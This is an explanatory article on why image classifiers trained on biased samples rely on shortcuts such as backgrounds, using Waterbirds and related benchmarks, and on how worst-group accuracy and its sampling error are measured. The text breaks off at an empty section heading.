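# How image and concept classifiers generalise beyond a biased training sample

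## Biased samples, groups and kinds of shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It usually learns from a training sample, a collection of pictures that people have already labelled. The sample is biased when it differs systematically from the pictures the program will later classify. If nearly every photograph of a duck shows water, a classifier that detects water will seem to detect ducks as long as the pictures keep coming from the same source. Researchers have studied this problem under several names, including shortcuts, dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces it mostly to how people select data, which can leave too few examples to decide between competing rules, over-represent some groups, or introduce sampling noise.

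Much of the research uses one dataset, Waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) calls it the most commonly used benchmark for the subject, and new work such as *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset and pasting them onto scenes from another dataset, Places. Seabirds (such as albatrosses and gulls) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) are labelled "waterbird", and all other species "landbird". The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.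 In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two.

The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such groups automatically, gives the full counts:

| | Training images | Share | Test images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% |
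| All | 4,795 | 100% | 5,794 | 100% |

A rule that uses only the background, labelling birds on water as waterbirds and birds on land as landbirds, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. On the test set it gets 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of 5,794 right, exactly half. Answering "landbird" every time would score 78% there. Both sets contain the same kinds of picture, and only their proportions differ.

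The collage makes the proportions easy to control, but natural photographs can have the same structure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* cites an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard image network recognised 55% of the training pictures of Rhodesian ridgeback dogs, but only 24% of those in which the dog wore no collar.

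### Groups, features and mixtures

The *class* is the label that the classifier must predict, here waterbird or landbird. An *attribute* is a property of the input other than the class, here the background. A *group*, or subgroup, is all the examples that share a class and an attribute value, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The *majority groups* are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation that holds for most of the training sample. The *minority groups* are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, which do not follow it.

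A *core feature* is a property that defines the class and keeps its link to the class when the data change, such as the shape of a bird. A *spurious feature*, or shortcut, predicts the class in the training sample but not in general. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark of dog breeds on different backgrounds, uses "spurious" more narrowly, for correlated features that the classifier uses. It counts that use as harmful when the feature alone triggers the prediction, with no object of the class in the picture. It also notes that people use context too. Guessing from the background is reasonable wherever the background keeps its link to the class, so whether a feature is spurious depends on where the classifier will be used.

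Ordinary training is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its class, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows with the error of the prediction. The formula contains no term for the group. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the terms in the average, so a classifier that misclassifies all of them can still reach 98.8% accuracy on the sample.

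When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in this way, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The worst-group score is poor, but well above the 0% that the background rule scores on waterbirds on land, so the network had also learned something about birds.

The 60% figure needs some care because the dataset has faults. *MaskTune* (Asgari, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reports that some background scenes already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" might also show a waterbird, and that some land birds were labelled "waterbird" because of similar species names. The second error seems to have persisted. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as "water", though none of them belongs to the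 kinds of bird that Sagawa and colleagues counted as waterbirds. After both corrections, ERM reached 80.8% on the worst group. The whole 20-point gain should not be credited to the corrections, because training settings can change this number by more than the corrections appear to. *ExMap* reports 76.8% for ERM on Waterbirds without mentioning any correction, and Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% when they stopped training after a single pass over the data.

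The remark that only the proportions moved has an exact form. Let P_g be the distribution of images within group g. Sagawa and colleagues, and after them Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat the training data and the test data as mixtures of the same groups with different weights:

P_train = Σ_g α_g P_g  and  P_test = Σ_g β_g P_g

The weights in each mixture are non-negative and add up to one; for Waterbirds they are the two "share" columns above. A classifier with accuracy A_g on group g scores Σ_g β_g A_g on the test data. The background rule has accuracy 1 on both majority groups and 0 on both minority groups, so its score is the total weight of the majority groups, which is 0.95 in training, 0.5 in the test set, and 0 in a test set made up only of minority groups. Because a weighted average cannot fall below the smallest value being averaged, a classifier will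 do no worse than its accuracy on its worst group, whatever the weights, which is why researchers report *worst-group accuracy*.

Test data are *in-distribution* when they come from the same distribution as the training sample (β = α in this notation) and *out-of-distribution* when they come from a different one. The Waterbirds test set is balanced, but the 97.3% above is an in-distribution figure because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four group accuracies by the training shares. The formula also assumes that each P_g stays fixed, so that a waterbird on land in the test set is the same sort of picture as a waterbird on land in training. The makers of Waterbirds could ensure this, but a hospital that buys a new scanner changes the pictures in every group at once, and no choice of weights describes that change.

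### Four basic shifts

Weights can differ in more than one way, and the differences ask different things of a classifier. Yang and colleagues sort them by splitting the input x into core features x_core and an attribute a, and then applying Bayes' theorem to the probability of class y:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the bird itself, which is assumed to be the same in the training and test data. The second is the evidence from the attribute and the third is how common the class is, and bias can enter through either of these.

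**Spurious correlation.** An attribute is correlated with a class in the training data but not in the test data, as a water background is with waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training sample. A water background appears behind 95.0% of them but behind only 25.9% of all birds. For a classifier that uses only the background, water therefore multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by 0.950/0.259, or about 3.7, and raises it to 85%. In the test set, water appears behind half of the waterbirds and half of all birds, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 22%. The classifier has to ignore the background there, even though it was good evidence in the training sample.

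Yang and colleagues measure the strength of such a correlation by normalised mutual information, 2I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)). Here I(A;Y) is how much knowing either the attribute A or the class Y reduces uncertainty about the other, and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each alone. The measure ranges from 0 for independence to 1 for a perfect match. It is about 0.67 for the Waterbirds training counts and 0 for the test counts.

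**Attribute imbalance.** Suppose a sample has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, nearly all photographed in daylight and a few dozen of each at dusk, while half the pictures in the test set show dusk. Dusk doesn't help predict the class, so the classifier has no shortcut to unlearn, but it must learn to recognise birds as well at dusk as in daylight from very few dusk pictures. Yang and colleagues place this shift in the second factor of their formula, but it doesn't quite fit there. If dusk is equally rare in both classes, P(a | y, x_core) equals P(a | x_core), so the factor is 1 and the formula predicts no bias. The difficulty in that case comes from estimating a rule from a small number of pictures, which the formula leaves out because it describes true probabilities.

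**Class imbalance.** Suppose a forest camera records 95 landbirds for every 5 waterbirds, and its owner trains a classifier on those images, then uses it at a lake shore where the two are equally common. The bias is in the third factor, P(y). The classifier will tend to label an unclear silhouette "landbird", which was the sensible guess in the forest. To do well at the lake, it must ignore the forest's base rate and judge the silhouette only by what the image shows.

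In **attribute generalisation**, the test data contain something absent from the training sample, such as birds on snow when no training picture shows snow. In the mixture formula, some group has α_g = 0 and β_g > 0. The missing thing may also be a form of the concept itself, an *untrained variant*, such as a puffin when the classifier learned "waterbird" from pictures without puffins. Yang and colleagues cover this case with Living17, a dataset of 17 classes of living things that uses some subtypes of each class for training and others for testing. Reweighting the sample cannot help directly, because it contains no examples of the missing group. The classifier needs a rule for the core feature that still holds for attributes or variants missing from the training sample. The training methods that Yang and colleagues compared did not improve performance on this shift, though several helped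 with spurious correlation and class imbalance.

Real datasets mix these shifts. Yang and colleagues mark Waterbirds as a case of the first three, and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), which uses a preprocessed version, describes a change in both backgrounds and class proportions. The original dataset's counts only partly support these descriptions. Land backgrounds fall from 74% of the training images to 50% of the test images, but the share of waterbirds barely changes, from 23.2% to 22.2%. The classes are therefore almost as unequal in the test data as in the training data, whereas Yang and colleagues' definition of class imbalance requires equal classes in the test data. A low worst-group score on Waterbirds is thus stronger evidence about the effect of backgrounds than about how a classifier copes when class proportions change.

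### Complete correlation, new combinations and altered images

The 240 training images in the minority groups make the correlation *incomplete*, because a rule based on the bird classifies them correctly and a rule based on the background does not. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) removed both minority groups. The two rules agree on all 4,555 remaining images, so the correct rule cannot be identified from them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call this a *complete correlation*, one in which the attribute predicts the training label perfectly. *Freeze then Train* (2022) uses another example, the Dominoes dataset, in which each image joins a picture of a car or a truck to a handwritten zero or one. Every car in the training data comes with a zero and every truck with a one, but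 the digit and the vehicle are not correlated in the test data.

When a correlation is incomplete, at 95% for example, a better use of the sample can in principle find the right rule. When it is 100%, the labels fit "car against truck" and "zero against one" equally well, and it is impossible to tell from them which distinction the labeller intended. That information has to come from outside the labelled sample, through a few further labels, prior knowledge, or unlabelled images on which Lee and colleagues train several classifiers to disagree. Not all formal definitions cover both cases. The definition given by Ye and colleagues requires the same attribute value to occur with more than one class in the training set, which is true of Waterbirds but not of Dominoes.

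An *unseen combination* is a class and an attribute value that both occur in training, but never together. Yang and colleagues also count this as attribute generalisation. In NICO++, a dataset of 60 classes in settings such as grass, water and dim light, they kept every pairing of class and setting with fewer than 75 images out of the training data and used it for validation and testing. A complete correlation also leaves combinations unseen, but the two cases differ in what the remaining groups show. Deleting only the 56 waterbirds on land from Waterbirds leaves the 184 landbirds on water, which are enough to refute the background rule, since it then scores 96% against 100% for the bird rule. However, a rule that labels an image "waterbird" only if it shows both a waterbird and a water background also fits every remaining image, and it would label a duck in a forest a landbird. A classifier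 that handles unseen combinations must favour the simpler rule, based on the bird alone, and apply it to a pairing absent from training. With 60 classes and many settings, the other pairings in NICO++ give much more support for that preference than the three remaining groups of Waterbirds can.

The ideas so far concern how often each kind of picture occurs, whereas a *counterfactual image* is a single picture that someone has altered so that one property contradicts what is usual. The Background Challenge, a test that Asgari and colleagues used, does this to ImageNet photographs by placing the object from one picture on a randomly chosen background. This allows a more controlled comparison than comparing groups. In an ordinary test set, the waterbirds on land and the waterbirds on water are different birds, and some may be harder to recognise whatever the background. When the same bird is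 shown on two backgrounds, a change in the classifier's answer can only come from the background or from traces of the editing.

Some alterations move an image into a group that is already in the training data, as when a mallard is moved from a lake to a forest. Others, such as giving a dog a fifth leg, produce an image that belongs to no group in the training data, and the weights α and β do not describe them. The correct answer for such an image depends on the question. The classifier should give the same answer as before the change if asked whether the picture shows a dog, but it should answer five if asked how many legs the animal has, even though no dog in its training sample had five legs.

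## Why training relies on the skew in the sample

A classifier can fail on rare groups although nothing went wrong in its training. A small calculation shows how. Suppose that a program gets two cues about each bird, one from its shape and one from the background. The shape cue points to the right class in 90% of images and the background cue in 95%. Waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and within each class the two cues err independently. Let s be +1 if the shape looks like a waterbird's and −1 if it looks like a landbird's, and let b be +1 for water and −1 for land. Bayes' theorem gives the log-odds of "waterbird", which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "landbird":

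log-odds = s · ln(0.90/0.10) + b · ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.20 s + 2.94 b

The program outputs "waterbird" when the sum is positive. No other rule based on these two cues has a lower expected logistic loss. This is the usual training loss, defined as minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class.

| Shape cue | Background cue | Share of images | Score for the true class | Answer |
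|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | +5.14 | right |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | +0.75 | right |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | −0.75 | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | −5.14 | wrong |

When shape and background conflict, the classifier follows the background. It therefore scores 95% on data like the sample but 0% on images whose background suggests the wrong class. A classifier that used only shape would score 90% in every group.

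In this example, the weights that minimise the training loss rely on the shortcut. The average loss is 0.119 with the weights above, 0.199 with the background alone and 0.325 with shape alone, so a better optimiser or more images from the same source would only bring a network closer to these weights. The shape cue lowers the loss by changing the classifier's confidence, but never changes its answer, which fits the finding that ordinary training still encodes core features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for ERM in regression, where relying on a spurious feature can reduce the test loss as long as the test data come from the training distribution.

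All of this depends on the shape cue being wrong more often than the background cue. If shape were right in 96% of images, its weight would be 3.18, and the classifier would follow shape whenever the two cues disagreed.

### Geometric and statistical skew

In many datasets the object's shape fully determines the class, yet networks trained on them still rely on the background. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why, using deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, a straight boundary on the core feature separates the classes perfectly, and the core feature has the same distribution in training and test data. The spurious feature takes only two values, is independent of the core feature within each class, and is a separate input to the classifier.

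The analysis starts from the max-margin classifier, the linear rule that leaves the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest training example. Equivalently, it is the rule with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its true class. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this rule if the classes are linearly separable and training continues forever. In the simplest version of Waterbirds, bird shape and background each take the value +1 or −1, so the examples fall on four points in a plane. The max-margin rule for these points ignores the background, however few birds stand on the unusual one, so this version cannot explain why trained classifiers rely on the background.

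The minority sample lacks variation in how hard the birds are to recognise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shape score always has the right sign but ranges from 0.2 for an awkward bird to 1 and above for a clear one. The large majority groups will contain some awkward birds, while a few dozen minority images may by chance contain none. To give every training image a score of at least 1, a rule based on shape alone needs a weight of 5, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. A rule with weight 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on the background also does so, because awkward majority birds get 0.33 + 0.67 and clear minority birds get at least 1.67 − 0.67. Its weight vector has length 1.80, the shortest that meets this requirement, so it is the max-margin rule. But it gives an awkward bird on a misleading background a score of 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and therefore the wrong label, although shape alone would have classified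 the bird correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*. They found that the weights needed to separate the classes by the core feature do grow with the number of training images, both for MNIST (handwritten digits) and for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they take the growth as given. Let r be the length of the smallest core-feature weights that fit the minority examples, divided by the length of the smallest that fit the whole sample. Their theorem bounds the weight w_b on a background feature with values ±1:

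1 − 2√r ≤ w_b ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 1/16, w_b is at least 0.5. Switching the background from helpful to misleading then lowers a score by at least 1, which is the full margin of the training images nearest the boundary. As the groups become equal in size, r approaches 1 and the upper bound forces w_b towards 0.

The theorem covers linear rules, but the authors saw similar failures in ResNets. In one experiment, they added a line to CIFAR-10 pictures and correlated its colour with the class during training only. Accuracy fell by at least 10 points on the shifted test data. In another, they tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a few green, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when they tested on green pictures only. They attribute this drop to a correlation that no viewer would notice, between the class and one component of the difference between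 two colour channels.

*Statistical skew* comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time, and it appears even in the four-point dataset. At the start, the loss is about the same on every image, so the first step moves the weights along the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its class (+1 or −1). If the background matches the class in 95% of images, this average is 1 for the shape and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the background, so the background gets nearly as much weight as the shape. Later steps could correct the proportion, but they shrink as the loss falls. Under exponential loss, the background weight settles near ½ ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.47, while the shape weight keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time. Halving the ratio of background weight to shape weight therefore requires squaring the training time.

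This skew alone would not cause errors on the four points, because the background weight always stays below the shape weight. It matters when it adds to a geometric skew, or when the background cue is stronger in the test data than in training. To isolate it in networks, the experiments used two copies of each picture in a sample, one with a helpful cue and one with a misleading cue. The helpful copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates cannot alter the geometry, yet a network for digits and a ResNet for CIFAR-10 were both more vulnerable to changes in the cue after this training than after training on the balanced copies.

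*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) supports the geometric part of this explanation. Its linear task contains a stable feature that predicts the label perfectly and a larger shortcut feature that predicts it imperfectly. ERM still relied on the shortcut and scored below 50% on the test data. Its final training loss was about 10⁻⁹, which rules out a failure to optimise. The paper attributes the result to ordinary training's tendency towards the max-margin rule.

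### Simplicity bias

Nagarajan and colleagues analyse two equally simple features, where the shortcut gains its weight from the proportions of the sample. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) instead varied the simplicity of the features in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A "linear" feature needs one piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate along five stretches of a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

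Researchers tested which features a trained network uses by shuffling some features among the test examples and leaving the rest in place. When one linear feature and many more complex 5-slab features each predicted the class perfectly, shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect. This held even when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed.

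The same paper introduced MNIST-CIFAR, which always pairs zeros with cars and ones with trucks, as Dominoes does. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, classified by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to use. Because the digit and vehicle always match, the experiment shows only which rule training favours when both fit the data.

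A further test is more troubling because the networks relied on the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it allowed only 95% accuracy, and paired it with 7-slab features that allowed 100%. The networks still used only the noisy feature, scoring 94.0% to 94.9% on test data. In the two-cue example, by contrast, the classifier relies on the background because it is the better predictor. The networks also reached 98.4% to 99.9% on their training data, more than the noisy feature permits, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions. Varying the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help, though Shah and colleagues caution that other settings might.

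These results appear to contradict the max-margin account. The networks learned a straight cut, although a boundary using every feature would have had a much wider margin. Shah and colleagues prove that training a network with one hidden layer picks the linear feature even when its margin is much smaller. Part of the conflict disappears because, as Pezeshki and colleagues remark in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a rule can have the widest margin in the space of a network's hidden features and a narrow one in the space of input images. Nagarajan and colleagues prove their results for linear rules, where a skewed margin can be read directly from the inputs.

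Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined simplicity bias and showed that networks with one hidden layer have it. Its cause is less settled. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which deeper non-linear models relied more on shortcuts, and one in which networks with random weights already favoured simple functions because of their activation functions. If that is right, gradient descent is only part of the cause. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) looks for the cause in the raw data instead. In a version of Coloured MNIST where 90% of the digits in one class are red and 90% in the other are green, colour accounts for 25.43% of the variance between images. The paper argues that networks learn such high-variance features early in training.

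*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines MNIST-CIFAR with a different method and disputes the claim that networks ignore the vehicles in the CIFAR half. It treats the top ranks in a network's spectrum as the most important features, and finds that networks generally do attend to the CIFAR half. Both findings may hold, because Shah and colleagues measured only outputs, and a network can represent a feature that doesn't affect its output.

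The amount of data also matters. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where the best rule has the smallest total length, counting both its description and the message that corrects its errors. A background rule that is wrong in 5% of images needs about 0.286 bits of correction per image. If a perfect shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), its total would become the smaller one after about 3,500 images. If the background matched the label in every image, this would never happen, because the background rule would have no errors to correct. The theory also predicts that a small sample can protect a classifier from an unreliable cue when that cue is the more complex one. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that networks used changed with the amount of data in the predicted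 order. The networks of Shah and colleagues may have had too little data for the 7-slab features to reduce the total length, although they had enough to learn those features alone.

### Gradient starvation

A feature that a network learns quickly can also stop it from learning another. With the logistic loss, each image's gradient is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class. At the start, p is about 0.5. Once the background alone gives an image a score of 4 for its true class, 1 − p is 0.018, less than 4% of its original value. The image still contains information about the bird's shape, but little gradient remains for learning it.

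*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for when frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues generalised the idea. They split a network's behaviour into features, each with a strength s in the training data and a final response z, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the response to feature 2 (dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0). They prove that, in very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training, this happens when the two features overlap across examples and feature 1 is stronger.

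"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" tests its account by adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty, called spectral decoupling, is on the square of the network's output score. It keeps the score from growing large and so preserves the gradient for other features. One test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. In classifying hair as blond or dark, the penalised network reached 83.2% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 40.4% for standard training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The penalty used for this dataset was a variant with four tuned parameters, so the gain partly reflects tuning.

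Their test on Coloured MNIST is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. ERM scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test set, while training with the penalty scored 70.0% and 68.4%. But a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit predicts the label 75% of the time and colour about 85%. This is the two-cue example again, with weights of 1.10 for the digit and 1.73 for colour. A network that minimised the expected loss perfectly would follow the colour and score 10% on the test set, with or without starvation. The penalty helps because it stops the network from reaching that optimum. Both networks scored 9.4% on images with colour but no digit, so both had learned the colour, but the penalised network's predictions from colour were much less confident, so the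 digit outweighed the colour when both were present. The authors also tuned every method using the test set, and they present the result only as a probe of the mechanism.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, removed the assumption of near-linear behaviour. In their data the class depends on whether two binary inputs differ (the XOR function), which no straight boundary can capture, while a third input agrees with the class except in a fraction λ of examples, the minority. They prove that a network with one hidden layer passes through distinct phases:

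1. Within a very short time, the weights on the shortcut take the signs that make it useful.
2. The shortcut and the XOR feature then both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with the number of inputs. By the end of this phase the network predicts from the shortcut alone.
3. Large scores on the majority examples reduce the gradient, and the growth of the XOR feature is almost completely suppressed.

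At the end of training, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as the number of inputs grows, even with enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as inputs are added.

When the minority share λ stays fixed, starvation seems to be temporary. Minority examples keep almost their full pull on the weights because the shortcut gets them wrong. In a simplified model of one neuron, the shortcut stops growing when its score reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.94 for a minority of 5%, the same as the background weight in the two-cue example. At that point the minority and the majority have equal total pull. Their pulls cancel on the shortcut but add up on the core feature, so the core feature keeps growing. Its growth rate, 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), is 0.28 for a minority of 5% and 0.09 for one of 1%. In simulations with large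 enough minorities, some neurons learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary because there is still no proof for whole networks.

### Memorised exceptions and model size

LaBonte and Muthukumar's network sees new examples at every step, so it can't memorise any of them. Ordinary training shows a network the same 56 waterbirds on land repeatedly, so it can remove their loss by memorising them. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares training with and without memorisation in a small model. When examples have no unique features, ERM first learns the shortcut, which fits the majority, and then shifts to the core feature because nothing else can fit the minority. When each example carries unique noise, the network uses that noise to fit the minority, and the loss no longer pushes it to learn the core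 feature.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how reliance on the skew depends on model size. They trained with a loss that gives every group equal total weight. On CelebA, they compared ResNets of different widths. The narrowest had an error of 25.6% on the worst test group, while those wide enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, they passed the frozen features of a pretrained network through between 1 and 10,000 random projections and fitted a linear rule to the output. The lowest error on the worst group, 26.6%, came with 90 projections, and no model large enough to fit all the training data did better than 42.4%. On both datasets, average error fell as the models grew.

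Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models settle on the rule that requires the least memorising. With the error rates of the two-cue example and a sample the size of Waterbirds (4,795 images), a background rule leaves about 240 exceptions to memorise, compared with about 480 for a shape rule. They make this precise in a linear model, where the squared length of the weights grows with the number of minority examples if the rule uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole sample if it uses a noisy core feature. Their simulations support the explanation. When 90% of the examples were in the majority groups, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model, but large models did better than small ones when the groups were balanced. The explanation requires the core feature to be noisier than the spurious one, but Nagarajan and colleagues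 showed that models can fail even when it isn't.

Larger networks are not always worse for minorities. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that under plain ERM greater size never hurt worst-group accuracy in the settings it covers, and that larger pretrained models consistently improved it on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The two papers differ mainly in the training objective. Giving minority images more weight can force a small model to find a rule that works for them, but a large model memorises them instead. Plain ERM does little to make a model of any size find such a rule, so greater size does less harm. Sagawa and colleagues also found that plain ERM performed poorly at every size they tried, and the improvement in the later paper probably comes largely from better pretrained features.

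*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces memorisation to a small set of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on the minority training examples but barely affect it on the majority. The paper links this to the gap between high training accuracy and poor test accuracy on minority groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the same account for small medical datasets, where a network can easily overfit the few minority images and keep its shortcut.

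On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues rose from 6.7% to 60.0% accuracy on its worst test group between the first pass over the data and the end of training. Memorised training images cannot explain this gain, so the network must also have kept learning about birds after it had learned the background.

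## Measuring accuracy on subgroups and shifted data

A classifier's reported accuracy can depend on how researchers weight the groups in the test data. In an invented example, a classifier is right on 99% of landbirds on land, 95% of landbirds on water, 65% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water.

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) define *average accuracy* as the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training sample. Here it is 97.6%, whereas the fraction of correct answers on the balanced Waterbirds test set would be 93.2%. *Group-balanced accuracy* is the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, 88.5%, and *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of them, 65%.

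The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is 32.6 points in this example, and it can be much larger. On SpuCoSun, a dataset that Joshi and colleagues built with four classes and sixteen groups, ERM averaged 96.0% but scored 29.3% on its worst group.

None of these figures shows how far a user can trust a particular answer. *Precision* does: it is the share of images with a given predicted label that really belong to that class. Precision means little within one group, where every image has the same class, so *worst-group precision* is the lowest precision over all pairs of background and predicted label. Suppose that a developer retrains the classifier above, and that it now answers "waterbird" more readily on land backgrounds, with no change on water. The counts for the land half of the test set become:

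| Birds on land backgrounds | Answer "waterbird" | Answer "landbird" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 642 waterbirds | 417 | 225 | 65% |
| Before: 2,255 landbirds | 23 | 2,232 | 99% |
| After: 642 waterbirds | 546 | 96 | 85% |
| After: 2,255 landbirds | 271 | 1,984 | 88% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 65% to 85%, but the precision of "waterbird" predictions on land falls from 95% (417/440) to 67% (546/817). Worst-group precision therefore falls from 84%, for "waterbird" on water, to 67%. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.5 to 1, so each point of accuracy lost on landbirds adds about 23 wrong "waterbird" predictions, while each point gained on waterbirds adds only about 6 right ones. A survey team that sends out a boat for every reported waterbird might prefer the old classifier, while a team that must not miss any would prefer the new one. Precision also depends on how common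 each class is, so a value measured on this test set would not hold at a lake where most birds are waterbirds.

### Sampling error and the lowest of several scores

A group accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of images. If the true accuracy is p and the test group has n independent images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. At 75% accuracy this gives

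- 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 133) = 7.4 points for a group of 133 images
- 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 642) = 3.3 points for a group of 642 images

An interval of one point either way would take about 7,200 images. The worst group is often the rarest, so the figure that matters most tends to be the noisiest. But the gap between the 60.0% and 76.8% that different papers reported for ERM on Waterbirds is much too large for sampling error to explain.

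The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For ten right answers out of ten, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, runs from 69% to 100%.

Comparisons between two methods are more precise than these intervals suggest, because both methods normally classify the same test images. Only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If two classifiers with similar accuracy disagree on 60 of 642 images, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±2.4 points, compared with ±4.7 if each were tested on a separate sample of 642. None of these intervals include the variation from retraining a network. On a second version of SpuCoSun, ERM scored 21.9% on the worst group, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points across training runs.

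Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. Suppose that a classifier's true accuracy is 75% in each of four groups. By chance, some groups will score above 75% and others below, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these scores. With 133 images per group, the expected minimum is about 1.03 standard errors below the true accuracy, or 71.1%. With 642 images per group, it is 73.2%. The bias grows with the number of groups, so sixteen groups of 133 images would give an expected minimum of 68.4%.

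When one group's accuracy is far below the rest, that group nearly always has the lowest measured accuracy, and taking the minimum introduces almost no bias. The bias is most harmful when a method has made the groups nearly equal in accuracy, or when someone compares datasets with different numbers of groups. One remedy is to find the worst group on half of the test images and measure its accuracy on the other half. Reporting every group's accuracy with its confidence interval also helps.

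### Accuracy on the line

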